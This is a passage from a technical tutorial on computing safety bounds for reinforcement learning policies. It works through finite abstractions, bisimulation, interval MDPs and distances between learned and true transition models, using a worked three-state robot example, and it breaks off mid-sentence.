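# Safety bounds for reinforcement learning policies from learned finite abstractions with uncertain transition probabilities

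## Policies, values and what a safety bound claims

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures in such a network. A safety bound is an upper limit on the policy's risk of failure that holds under stated assumptions.

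If the system had a few dozen states and engineers knew all its probabilities, they could find the risk by solving linear equations. Real systems rarely meet these conditions. A drone's position and speed, for example, vary continuously, and nobody knows the exact distribution of the wind. One way to handle both problems is to group the states into finitely many classes, estimate from data how often the system moves from one class to another, compute the policy's risk in the resulting small model, and add an allowance for the difference between that model and the real system.

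The safety bound applies to the risk over a whole run of the system. Much of the verification literature that Marzari and colleagues survey instead covers single decisions, with methods for checking whether a network picks an unsafe action for any input in some region. A policy can pass every such check and still fail, because small errors compound over many steps.

### States, actions and policies

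The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the system moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a delivery drone, the state might include position, speed and battery charge, the actions would be motor commands, and gusts of wind would make the next state random. The true model is the MDP that describes the real system, which nobody knows exactly. The learned model is the finite MDP, or set of MDPs, estimated from data.

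A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a distribution over actions, to each state. A policy can also depend on the history, but in a finite MDP this does not increase the maximum expected discounted reward, a standard result restated in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). If a system must reach a target within ten steps, however, the best action in a state can depend on how many steps are left, as Badings (2025) observes in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*.

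Fixing the policy removes all choice from the MDP. What remains is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with probabilities

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Badings calls calculating a number from such a chain an evaluation problem, and searching for a good policy a synthesis problem. Bounding the risk of a trained policy is an evaluation problem.

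A chain with three states will serve as the example throughout. Suppose that someone has watched a robot under a fixed policy, sorted its situations into Normal, Warning and Failed, and estimated these probabilities for one step:

| From | To Normal | To Warning | To Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Warning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Failed state is absorbing, meaning the chain never leaves it. The robot cannot fail directly from Normal, and most warnings end with a return to Normal.

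### Value and discounting

The value of a policy from a state $s$ is the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ that it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one.

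Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite when rewards are bounded. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that this justification is unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain what the factor means, and starts instead from an undiscounted process that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. A reward at step $t$ then counts only if the process is still running, which has probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total equals the discounted value. A discount of 0.9 corresponds to a mean lifetime of ten steps. In the paper's example, a process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years has a discount of about 0.999998.

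*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that the lifetime reading of discounting assumes the same chance of ending in every state and after every action, whereas real interruptions may depend on both. Another reason to discount is computational. The contraction property makes repeated updates converge to one solution, but the equations for some safety objectives need not have it, so *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount to restore it.

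### Safety as a probability of reaching failure

Let some of the states be failure states, and let $T$ be the first step at which the system is in one of them, with $T = \infty$ if it never is. Here, a policy is safe if failure has a low probability. There are several ways to make this definition exact, and they can give very different numbers for the same system.

The probability of failing within $k$ steps is $\Pr(T \le k)$, where $T$ is the time of the first failure. The probability of ever failing is $\Pr(T < \infty)$, which *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) requires to be at most a threshold $\nu$. The probability of avoiding a set is one minus the probability of reaching it, so either determines the other. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives both forms, with and without a limit on the number of steps.

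Many tasks end, and for these the natural objective is to reach a goal without failing first. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) express safety this way in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) instead measures the probability of visiting an unsafe state before the episode terminates. A textbook example of such probabilities is the drunkard's walk in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*. A man starts at corner 1, 2 or 3 of a street and walks one block left or right with equal probability until he reaches his home, at corner 0, or a bar, at corner 4. If the bar counts as failure, his probability of getting home without failing is 3/4 from corner 1 and 1/4 from corner 3. Failure is not certain because home is also absorbing, meaning that he never leaves once he arrives.

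The robot can fail from any state. From Normal, it can reach Failed in two steps, through Warning, with probability $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. From Warning, the chance of failing within two steps is larger. So wherever the robot is, it survives the next two steps with probability at most 0.995, and the next $2n$ steps with probability at most $0.995^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. LibreTexts gives the same argument for any finite chain that can reach an absorbing state from every state. If failure is the only absorbing state and is reachable from every state, the undiscounted probability of eventual failure is exactly 1.

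The unbounded probability of failure is nearly useless as a safety measure for long-running systems, because it would be 1 both for this robot and for one that fails a thousand times less often. The probability of failure within a finite horizon does differ between them. Starting from Normal, the example chain fails with probability 0.046 within 10 steps, 0.41 within 100 steps and 0.995 within 1,000 steps. The expected time to failure is 190 steps.

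### The discounted failure value

Another option is to discount each failure by the time $T$ at which it occurs. The discounted failure value is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where a run that never fails contributes 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an immediate failure counts 1, a failure after ten steps counts about 0.35, and a failure after 100 steps counts almost nothing. Under the lifetime interpretation, this value is the probability that the system fails before a random stopping time that is independent of its behavior. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives the equivalent for reaching a goal while avoiding failure, which is the probability that the system reaches the goal before it fails and before the stopping time.

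This quantity is an expected discounted reward. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) make the target states absorbing and assign a reward of $1-\gamma$ to every step spent there. The discounted rewards from the first visit, at step $T$, onward then add up to $\gamma^T$. Taking the failure states as the target gives the failure value, so a theorem about discounted rewards also applies to discounted risk.

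To compute the value in the example, write $V_N$ and $V_W$ for the failure values from Normal and Warning, and give Failed the value 1. Each value equals 0.9 times the average value of the next state:

$$V_N = 0.9\,(0.95\,V_N + 0.05\,V_W)$$
$$V_W = 0.9\,(0.8\,V_N + 0.1\,V_W + 0.1 \times 1)$$

The equation for Normal simplifies to $0.145\,V_N = 0.045\,V_W$, so $V_N \approx 0.310\,V_W$. The equation for Warning simplifies to $0.91\,V_W = 0.72\,V_N + 0.09$. Substituting gives $0.687\,V_W \approx 0.09$, and hence

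$$V_W \approx 0.131, \qquad V_N \approx 0.041.$$

These are the nominal values, which hold if the learned chain is exactly right. They depend heavily on the discount. The value from Normal is 0.34 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.84 at $\gamma = 0.999$. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that discounted reachability approaches the undiscounted probability as the discount approaches 1, so for this chain the value rises to 1.

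A reader who sees "failure value 0.041" could easily take it for the chance that the robot ever fails. It is not, and the error goes in the dangerous direction. Since $\gamma^T$ is never more than 1, the discounted value can only understate the probability of failure, and an upper bound on it gives no upper bound on the chance of failing eventually. It does limit the chance of failing within $k$ steps, because every such failure counts for at least $\gamma^k$:

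$$\Pr(T \le k) \le \frac{V}{\gamma^k}.$$

For ten steps from Normal, this gives 0.117, while the true value for the chain is 0.046. Beyond 30 steps, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality holds trivially. When the task is to reach a goal, the understatement is harmless, because a lower bound on the discounted probability of success is also a lower bound on the undiscounted probability.

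Discounting can also change which of two policies looks better. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the discount does not affect the ranking when every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the end. When episodes can stop early, the discount favours policies that succeed sooner, even if they succeed no more often. When applied to failure, it favours a policy that has an accident later over one that has an accident immediately, even if both are equally likely to have one eventually. That preference is reasonable for some systems, since a later accident leaves more time for maintenance or for a person to intervene. For others, it is better to report the finite-horizon probability.

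### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities so far describe randomness in the system. A safety bound must also account for uncertainty about those probabilities. Badings illustrates the difference with a drone flying in a straight line. In each half-hour it covers 55 km in weak wind, 50 km in medium wind and 45 km in strong wind. If each wind has probability 1/3, the distance after an hour is random, but the model is fully known, so we can calculate that the drone covers less than 100 km with probability exactly 1/3.

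Now suppose that the wind probabilities are estimated from limited weather records and are known only to lie within ranges, 0.2 to 0.5 for strong wind and 0.15 to 0.4 for weak wind. The chance of covering less than 100 km could then be anything from 0.20 to 0.60. More records would narrow that range, but the wind would vary as much as before and the drone would still fall short on some days. Researchers call randomness in the system aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

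The robot's 0.041 accounts only for the randomness, because the calculation treated 0.05 and 0.1 as exact. Both are estimates, and the real robot can differ from the learned chain for three reasons.

The simplest source of uncertainty is too little data. If the robot was recorded in Warning only 20 times, the estimate of 0.1 rests on two failures, and one failure more or less would have changed it to 0.15 or 0.05. Safety data tend to be scarce where they matter, because a reasonably good policy seldom visits the states from which it fails.

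Grouping states introduces a second error. A concrete state is a state of the real system, and an abstract state such as Warning is a group of concrete states that the model treats as one. Warning might include a robot with a weak battery beside its charger and a robot with the same battery at the far end of a warehouse. If the first fails with probability 0.02 at the next step and the second with probability 0.18, the learned probability of 0.1 is wrong for both, though it is their average if both occur equally often. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not remove this error. Grouping is justified when the states in each group behave alike, or nearly alike.

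The policy may also change between verification and use. Delgrange and colleagues (2021) start with a policy from any reinforcement learning method and train a neural encoder that maps continuous states to discrete ones. Training also produces a distilled policy, a simpler imitation of the original that acts on the discrete states. The guarantee covers only this distilled policy, so it does not apply if the original is deployed instead. The encoder can also cause a mismatch. Delgrange and colleagues (2023) report that the earlier method learned a stochastic encoder, which users had to make deterministic or rebuild from data at deployment to obtain the guarantee. Their newer method learns a deterministic encoder from the start.

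### The form of the guarantee

A bound that allows for these errors has the following shape. Let $D$ be the data, let $B(D)$ be the number that the method computes from them, and let $V^\pi_{\text{true}}(s_0)$ be the failure value of the deployed policy in the true model from the initial state $s_0$. The claim is

$$\Pr_D\big(V^\pi_{\text{true}}(s_0) \le B(D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Guarantees of this type are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The confidence level $1-\delta$ is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that the method returns a valid bound.

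Suppose a method reports a bound of 0.08 with 95% confidence. The 0.08 is an upper bound on the robot's discounted risk of failure. The 95% confidence means that if many teams each collected their own data and ran the method, in the long run at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true value. The true value is fixed, and a team cannot tell from its own output whether its bound is too low.

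The bound applies to the intended use only if the policy, the discount and the initial state (or distribution of initial states) are the ones it was computed for, and the environment behaves as it did when the data were collected. Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch and changing environments among the field's open problems. They also list the question of whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with its system, or to a set of possible environments.

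There are two main ways to compute $B(D)$. One takes the nominal value, 0.041 in the example, and adds an allowance for how far the learned model may be from the true one. The other keeps every model the data have not ruled out and reports the worst value among them. Either way, an operator who can tolerate a failure value of at most $\nu$ may accept the policy if $B(D) \le \nu$. A larger $B(D)$ does not show that the policy is dangerous, since the data may be too few or the grouping too coarse to certify a safe policy.

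## When a finite abstraction represents the real system

The robot's three states represent many more real situations. The failure value of 0.041 is informative about the real robot only if the grouping keeps the differences that affect failure. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods for reinforcement learning policies work on some abstraction of the policy and its environment, so anyone relying on a guarantee needs to know what the abstraction keeps and drops.

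### The abstraction map

An abstraction begins with a map $\phi$ that assigns every concrete state $s$ to one abstract state $\phi(s)$. When the real system moves to a new concrete state, the map places that state in a group. Adding up the probabilities of all the concrete states in a group therefore gives the probability of landing in it. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

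$$\Pr(\bar s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' :\, \phi(s') = \bar s'} P(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $\bar s'$ is an abstract state. In a continuous system, an integral replaces the sum.

The outcomes of this distribution are abstract states, but the distribution still depends on the concrete state $s$ from which the system starts. A finite model needs a single distribution for each abstract state $\bar s$ and action. The usual choice is a weighted average over the concrete states inside:

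$$\bar P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, a) = \sum_{s :\, \phi(s) = \bar s} w(s,a)\, \Pr(\bar s' \mid s, a).$$

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, require only that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each group. If someone learns the model by counting transitions, each concrete state's weight is proportional to how often the agent acted from it. The robot's 0.1 chance of failing from Warning is a weighted average of this kind, with equal weights on 0.02 beside the charger and 0.18 at the far end of the warehouse.

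### Exact bisimulation

The weights make no difference if all the concrete states in a group have the same distribution over abstract states. Bisimulation formalizes this condition. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Milner and Park invented it around 1980 for the theory of concurrent programs, and later researchers extended it to probabilistic systems and MDPs.

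Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the condition for MDPs. Two equivalent states $s_1$ and $s_2$ must satisfy, for every action $a$ and every equivalence class $C$,

$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(C \mid s_1,a) = \Pr(C \mid s_2,a).$$

For safety, equivalent states must also have the same labels, such as "failure". Because the condition compares probabilities of reaching classes, two states can be equivalent even if they lead to entirely different successors. In Upworld, a test problem from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid moves left, right or up and earns a reward only for reaching the top row. Every cell in a row has the same rewards and leads to the same rows, so a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide reduces from 40 states to 10, and a wider grid of the same height would also reduce to 10.

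Bisimulation preserves values because equality carries over from one step to the next. Let $V_k(s)$ be the expected discounted reward over the next $k$ steps, and take a policy that chooses the same action $a$ throughout each class. With no steps left, $V_0$ is zero everywhere. Now suppose that $V_k$ takes a single value $V_k(C)$ on each class. Then

$$V_{k+1}(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_C \Pr(C \mid s,a)\, V_k(C).$$

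The right-hand side is the same for any two states in the same class, so $V_{k+1}$ is also constant on each class. The small model satisfies the same equation, so it gives the same values, and taking $k \to \infty$ extends the result to the infinite sum.

One can find such a grouping by splitting a coarse partition. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that takes any starting partition and returns its coarsest refinement in which all states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group. For the robot, a natural starting partition has one group for failure and one for everything else. The second group splits immediately because its members fail at the next step with probability 0, 0.02 or 0.18. That split can force others. Some Normal situations may lead mostly to warnings beside the charger and others to warnings at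 the far end of the warehouse, and these now belong in different groups even if they produce warnings equally often. Splitting continues until the states within each group have matching transition probabilities to every group.

In a real system, splitting states that are not bisimilar tends to continue until almost every state is in a class of its own. Ferns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-state MDP in which two states move to a rewarding state with probabilities $1-p$ and $1-q$. The two states are bisimilar only if $p = q$, although a tiny difference between $p$ and $q$ would hardly affect their values. Probabilities estimated from data almost always differ slightly.

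### Approximate aggregation

The obvious remedy is to merge states that are nearly alike. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013, first presented in 1997) calls a partition $\epsilon$-homogeneous if any two states in the same group have rewards within $\epsilon$ of each other and, for every action, probabilities of moving to each group that also differ by at most $\epsilon$. The two kinds of warning have failure probabilities 0.16 apart, so they can share a group when $\epsilon$ is 0.2, if their other probabilities are also close enough, but not when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

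The same splitting procedure works, but its result is no longer unique. Suppose a third kind of warning fails with probability 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.1. It could join the warnings at 0.02 or those at 0.18, but all three cannot be together because 0.02 and 0.18 differ by more than the tolerance. Which choice is better depends on the later splits it causes. Dean and colleagues choose arbitrarily, so they do not guarantee the smallest partition. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

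Even-Dar and Mansour also argue against measuring similarity by the largest single difference between transition probabilities, and recommend the L1 distance, which adds up the differences. If one state moves to each of 100 groups with probability 0.01, and another moves to each of 100 different groups with probability 0.01, the two states never lead to the same group. The largest single difference is still only 0.01, while the L1 distance is 2, the highest possible value.

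Even a small tolerance can be costly over many steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, Starre and colleagues restate a known limit on the value lost by choosing the best policy in an abstract model with $n$ states and tolerance $\eta$:

$$\frac{2\eta\,(1 + \gamma(n-1))}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With three abstract states and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is $560\,\eta$. No policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so the limit is uninformative once $\eta$ reaches about 0.018. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.0017. The formula concerns choosing a policy, while a safety bound evaluates a given one, but the error accumulates similarly in both cases.

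### Approximation and over-approximation

A finite model can count as valid by either of two standards. An approximating abstraction meets one of them by having a single distribution for each abstract state and action that is close to the true distribution. The value computed from this abstraction could be above or below the true value, so it needs an allowance for error.

An over-approximating abstraction has a range for each transition, wide enough to cover every concrete state inside:

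$$L(\bar s, a, \bar s') \le \Pr(\bar s' \mid s, a) \le U(\bar s, a, \bar s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } \bar s.$$

Dean and colleagues introduced such models as bounded-parameter MDPs, and most authors now call them interval MDPs. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents them alongside ordinary finite MDPs as a way to abstract a stochastic system. For the robot, the probability of moving from Warning to Failed would become a range from 0.02 to 0.18.

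The worst value in an interval model is a bound on its own, with no allowance to add. Let $F_k(s)$ be the true probability of failing within $k$ steps from $s$, and $W_k(\bar s)$ the highest such probability that the ranges permit. Assume again that the policy acts alike throughout each group. With no steps left, both are 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. If $F_k(s) \le W_k(\phi(s))$ holds for every state, then from any state that has not failed

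$$F_{k+1}(s) \;\le\; \sum_{\bar s'} \Pr(\bar s' \mid s)\, W_k(\bar s') \;\le\; W_{k+1}(\phi(s)),$$

where $\Pr(\bar s' \mid s)$ is the true probability of moving to $\bar s'$ under the policy. The second inequality holds because the true probabilities lie within the ranges and $W_{k+1}$ is the maximum over everything in the ranges.

This argument doesn't require the real system to be one of the models in the interval family, and Dean and colleagues point out that it generally isn't. The robot's chance of failing from Warning is 0.02 on some visits and 0.18 on others, which no model with one fixed probability can reproduce. The bound still holds because the worst case allows the probability to vary within the range at every step.

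If an approximating model's error allowance is too small, its bound can fall below the true risk. An over-approximating model gives a correct bound, but the bound may be too high to be useful if the model's probability ranges are very wide.

### A rare dangerous state in a common group

The difference matters most when a group mixes common, safe states with rare, dangerous ones. Suppose that a robot reaches an abstract state called Junction from either a corridor or a ramp. Coming from the corridor, it fails at the next step with probability 0.01. Coming off the ramp, it is moving faster and fails with probability 0.5. The abstraction ignores speed and merges the two cases. Under the current policy, 99% of visits come from the corridor and 1% from the ramp, so a model learned from plenty of data has a failure probability of

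$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0149.$$

The difference between the model's failure probability and the true one averages about 0.01 over all visits, so a check on the same data would find little wrong. But for the 1% of visits that come off the ramp, the difference is 0.485.

Now suppose that the operator installs a new policy that does the same things at the junction but uses both routes equally often. The robot's behaviour in each concrete state has not changed, yet the average failure probability is now

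$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.255,$$

about 17 times higher. The model's average error rises from about 0.01 to about 0.245. More data from the old policy would only have confirmed 0.0149.

The abstract process also need not be Markov, even when the underlying system is Markov in its concrete states. The robot's risk is 0.0149 if we know only that it is at the junction, but 0.5 if we also know that it came off the ramp, so the previous abstract state carries information that the current one lacks. If the speed at each visit were instead drawn independently, with a 1% chance of being dangerous, knowing the history would not change the risk estimate and a fixed 0.0149 would be correct.

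In the doctoral thesis *Lost in abstraction*, Starre (2025) describes the problem as perceptual aliasing. An agent that sees only abstract states cannot distinguish the concrete states within each one, so a fully observable problem becomes partially observable. Exact bisimulation avoids this because knowing the concrete state would not change the prediction. The hidden information can also make successive samples from an abstract state statistically dependent, which complicates learning.

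The range from 0.01 to 0.5 is valid whichever route the robot took and however often the policy uses each, because any mixture of the two cases has a failure probability within that range. It would be invalid only if the robot could be at the junction in a third condition with a failure probability outside the range, or if a new policy took an action there that the range did not cover.

This protection makes the bound pessimistic because the worst case assumes a risk of 0.5 on every visit, more than 30 times the current average. Adding speed to the abstract state is a better remedy. It splits the group into two halves, each with an exact probability, and lets the model represent how often the robot arrives in each condition.

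### Keeping failure states separate

An approximating model must preserve labels, meaning that no abstract state may contain both failure and non-failure states, however rare such mixing is. Reaching a mixed state doesn't settle whether the system has failed. Labelling it safe removes real failures from the calculation, so the computed risk can be zero for a policy that fails regularly, while labelling it as failure counts harmless visits as failures.

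Exact bisimulation includes this condition. A splitting algorithm that starts by separating failure states from non-failure states satisfies it, because splitting never merges groups. For the discounted failure value, the reward depends only on whether the system has failed, so states with the same label also have the same reward.

An abstraction can give a valid upper bound on risk as long as it never underestimates the risk. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) meets this condition by marking an abstract state as failing if any concrete state inside it fails. The bound stays valid but rises whenever a large abstract state overlaps the edge of the failure region.

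### When the policy varies within a group

So far we have assumed that the policy acts the same way in every state of a group. A neural network may not, since it receives the concrete state and can brake in one part of a group and accelerate in another. Two states can therefore have the same $\Pr(\bar s' \mid s, a)$ for every action but different transition probabilities under the policy. A bisimulation of the environment is then no longer a bisimulation of the system under that policy. One solution is to deploy a distilled policy that takes only abstract states as input, as Delgrange and colleagues do. To verify the original network, the abstraction has to represent how the network's actions vary within each group.

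For policies that pick a single action in each state, splitting the abstract states is enough. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) divides each abstract state into boxes within which the network always takes the same action. The finite model treats the choice of box as unknown, and its maximum failure probability over all choices is an upper bound on the real controller's failure probability. The randomness in the model comes from faults, such as an action that fails to execute or executes twice.

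Splitting alone doesn't work for probabilistic policies, because their action probabilities usually change gradually from state to state and may not be constant on any region. The 2022 method uses ranges instead. It has four steps:

1. For each region of states and each action, compute a region that contains every possible successor.
2. Divide the starting region into parts and find a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action in each part.
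3. Turn these limits into transition ranges, adding them together where several actions lead to the same successor region.
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps, over all parts and all probabilities in the ranges.

For example, suppose a policy brakes with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout one part and otherwise accelerates, and the two actions lead to different regions. The transition probability is then between 0.7 and 0.9 for the region reached by braking and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the region reached by accelerating.

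Bacci and Parker compute the limits in the second step with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sampling alone would not be enough, because an untested state might produce a probability outside the limits. The method can represent their networks exactly because each hidden unit either outputs zero or acts linearly. It finds the highest and lowest score that the network gives each action within the region. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, so applying it to one action's highest score and the other actions' lowest scores gives an upper limit on that action's probability. This limit is safe, but it can be loose because the extreme scores may occur at different states.

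Bacci and Parker prove by induction on the number of steps that the result is an upper bound. Their proof sets every transition probability to its upper limit, although those limits can add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds because the policy's actual probabilities are within the ranges, and the same induction works with them.

#### Refinement and results

Wide ranges would make the bound useless, so the method keeps splitting each region until the upper and lower limits on each action's probability differ by no more than a threshold. It first samples 1,000 states from the region. If their action probabilities differ by more than the threshold, it splits the region immediately. Otherwise, it checks the region with the slower exact calculation. To decide where to cut, it tries a fixed set of directions and chooses the cut that best separates states with high and low probabilities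 of an action, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard loss function for classification. The regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general polyhedra.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on policies for three simulated tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, avoiding hitting the car in front, and balancing a pendulum. An optional shortcut, listed below as merging, saves time by absorbing a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

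| Task | Steps | Regions | Threshold | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
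| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

A finer abstraction lowers the bound for cruise control from 0.62 to 0.031 and the bound for the ball from 0.63 to 0. Bacci and Parker attribute such differences to overestimation by the coarser abstractions, which can group so many states together that the groups overlap the failure region. More flexible shapes don't always lower the bound. On cruise control with merging, general polyhedra with a threshold of 0.33 gave a bound of 0.47, while octagons gave 0.078.

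These results cover small problems. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and the horizons in the table are typically the longest that could be checked within three hours. Building the abstraction took most of that time.

The method also assumes a known environment model. In these experiments the environment was deterministic, so the policy's choices were the only source of randomness. The guarantee would not hold for a real car whose brakes behave differently from the model.

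If the dynamics are unknown, the transition ranges must come from data and must also cover unsampled states. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings et al., 2025) builds interval MDPs from noisy observations and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart the successors of two nearby states can be. Observations at some points of a region therefore constrain the behaviour at the others. A cautious Lipschitz bound can make the model coarser. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a cautious bound may enlarge the reachable regions enough to add transitions that never appear in the data.

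In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) prove that, with a stated confidence, their learned ranges cover every concrete state in each region. Their model is factored, meaning it breaks the transition function into smaller pieces. On their benchmarks, it raised the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification by up to 25 percentage points over an unfactored interval method and used up to 23 times less memory. Verifying an existing neural policy in an unknown environment would require combining learned ranges like these with limits on the policy's action probabilities.

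## Measuring the distance between learned and true transition models

An approximating abstraction needs an error allowance whose size depends on how far the learned transition probabilities are from the true ones. For a concrete state $s$ and action $a$, let $p$ be the true distribution over the next abstract state and $q$ the learned model's distribution for the abstract state $\phi(s)$ and the same action. There are several measures of the distance between $p$ and $q$, and they can give very different values for the same error.

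In the robot example, the learned chain moves from Warning to Normal, Warning or Failed with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. For finitely many states, it equals half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

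For the robot, the total variation distance is half of $0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05$, or 0.1. The two chains differ most in the probability of returning to Normal, which is 0.8 in the learned chain and 0.7 in the true one. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, but Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that some authors omit the factor of one half, which doubles every value.

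Total variation limits the change in the expectation of any bounded function. If $f$ takes values between $m$ and $M$, then

$$|\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f| \le (M - m)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

because the two distributions differ only in where they put a share $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ of the probability, and moving that share changes the average by at most $M-m$ per unit moved. The robot's failure values are 0.041 in Normal, 0.131 in Warning and 1 in Failed. The expected failure value of the state after Warning is therefore 0.146 in the learned chain and 0.198 under the true probabilities, a change of 0.052. The inequality allows up to $0.959 \times 0.1 \approx 0.096$. The change would reach that limit if the whole 0.1 had gone from Normal to Failed.

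The factor $M-m$ is easy to get wrong. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) defines total variation with the factor of one half, but its general inequality uses the largest absolute value of $f$ in place of $M-m$. For a function that ranges from $-1$ to 1, the resulting bound is too small by a factor of two. The bound still holds for failure values because they lie between 0 and 1.

### Wasserstein distance

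Total variation treats all states as equally different from one another. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich metric, starts from a chosen distance $d(x,y)$ between states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, explain it with a pile of sand and a hole of the same volume. A transport plan $\lambda(x,y)$ gives the amount of sand to carry from $x$ to $y$, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

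$$W_d(p,q) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{x,y} \lambda(x,y)\, d(x,y),$$

where the plan must start from one distribution and end at the other.

If the robot's states lie on a line, with Normal at 0, Warning at 1 and Failed at 2, one transport plan turns the learned distribution into the true one by moving probability 0.05 from Normal to Warning, a distance of 1, and 0.05 from Normal to Failed, a distance of 2. Multiplying each probability by the distance it moves and adding the results gives $0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15$.

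The same number comes from a second formula, called the dual form:

$$W_d(p,q) = \max_f\, |\mathbb{E}_p f - \mathbb{E}_q f| \quad\text{over all } f \text{ with } |f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

The condition means that $f$ has a slope of at most 1, measured in the distance $d$. One such function is the state's position on the line. Its average is 0.3 under the learned distribution and 0.45 under the true one, a difference of 0.15, so no transport plan can move the probability an average distance of less than 0.15.

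The dual form also shows that if $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning its slope is at most $K$, its expectation differs between $p$ and $q$ by at most $K\,W_d(p,q)$. The robot's failure value rises by 0.09 from Normal to Warning and by 0.869 from Warning to Failed, so $K$ is 0.869 and the expected failure value changes by at most 0.130. Total variation gives a tighter limit here, 0.096.

#### When the two distances agree

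Now set the distance between any two distinct states to 1. The cost of a plan is then simply the amount of probability that moves. At each state, the smaller of the two probabilities can stay where it is. For the robot, $0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9$ stays and the remaining 0.1 moves, which is the total variation distance. The same argument works for any two distributions on a finite set, since

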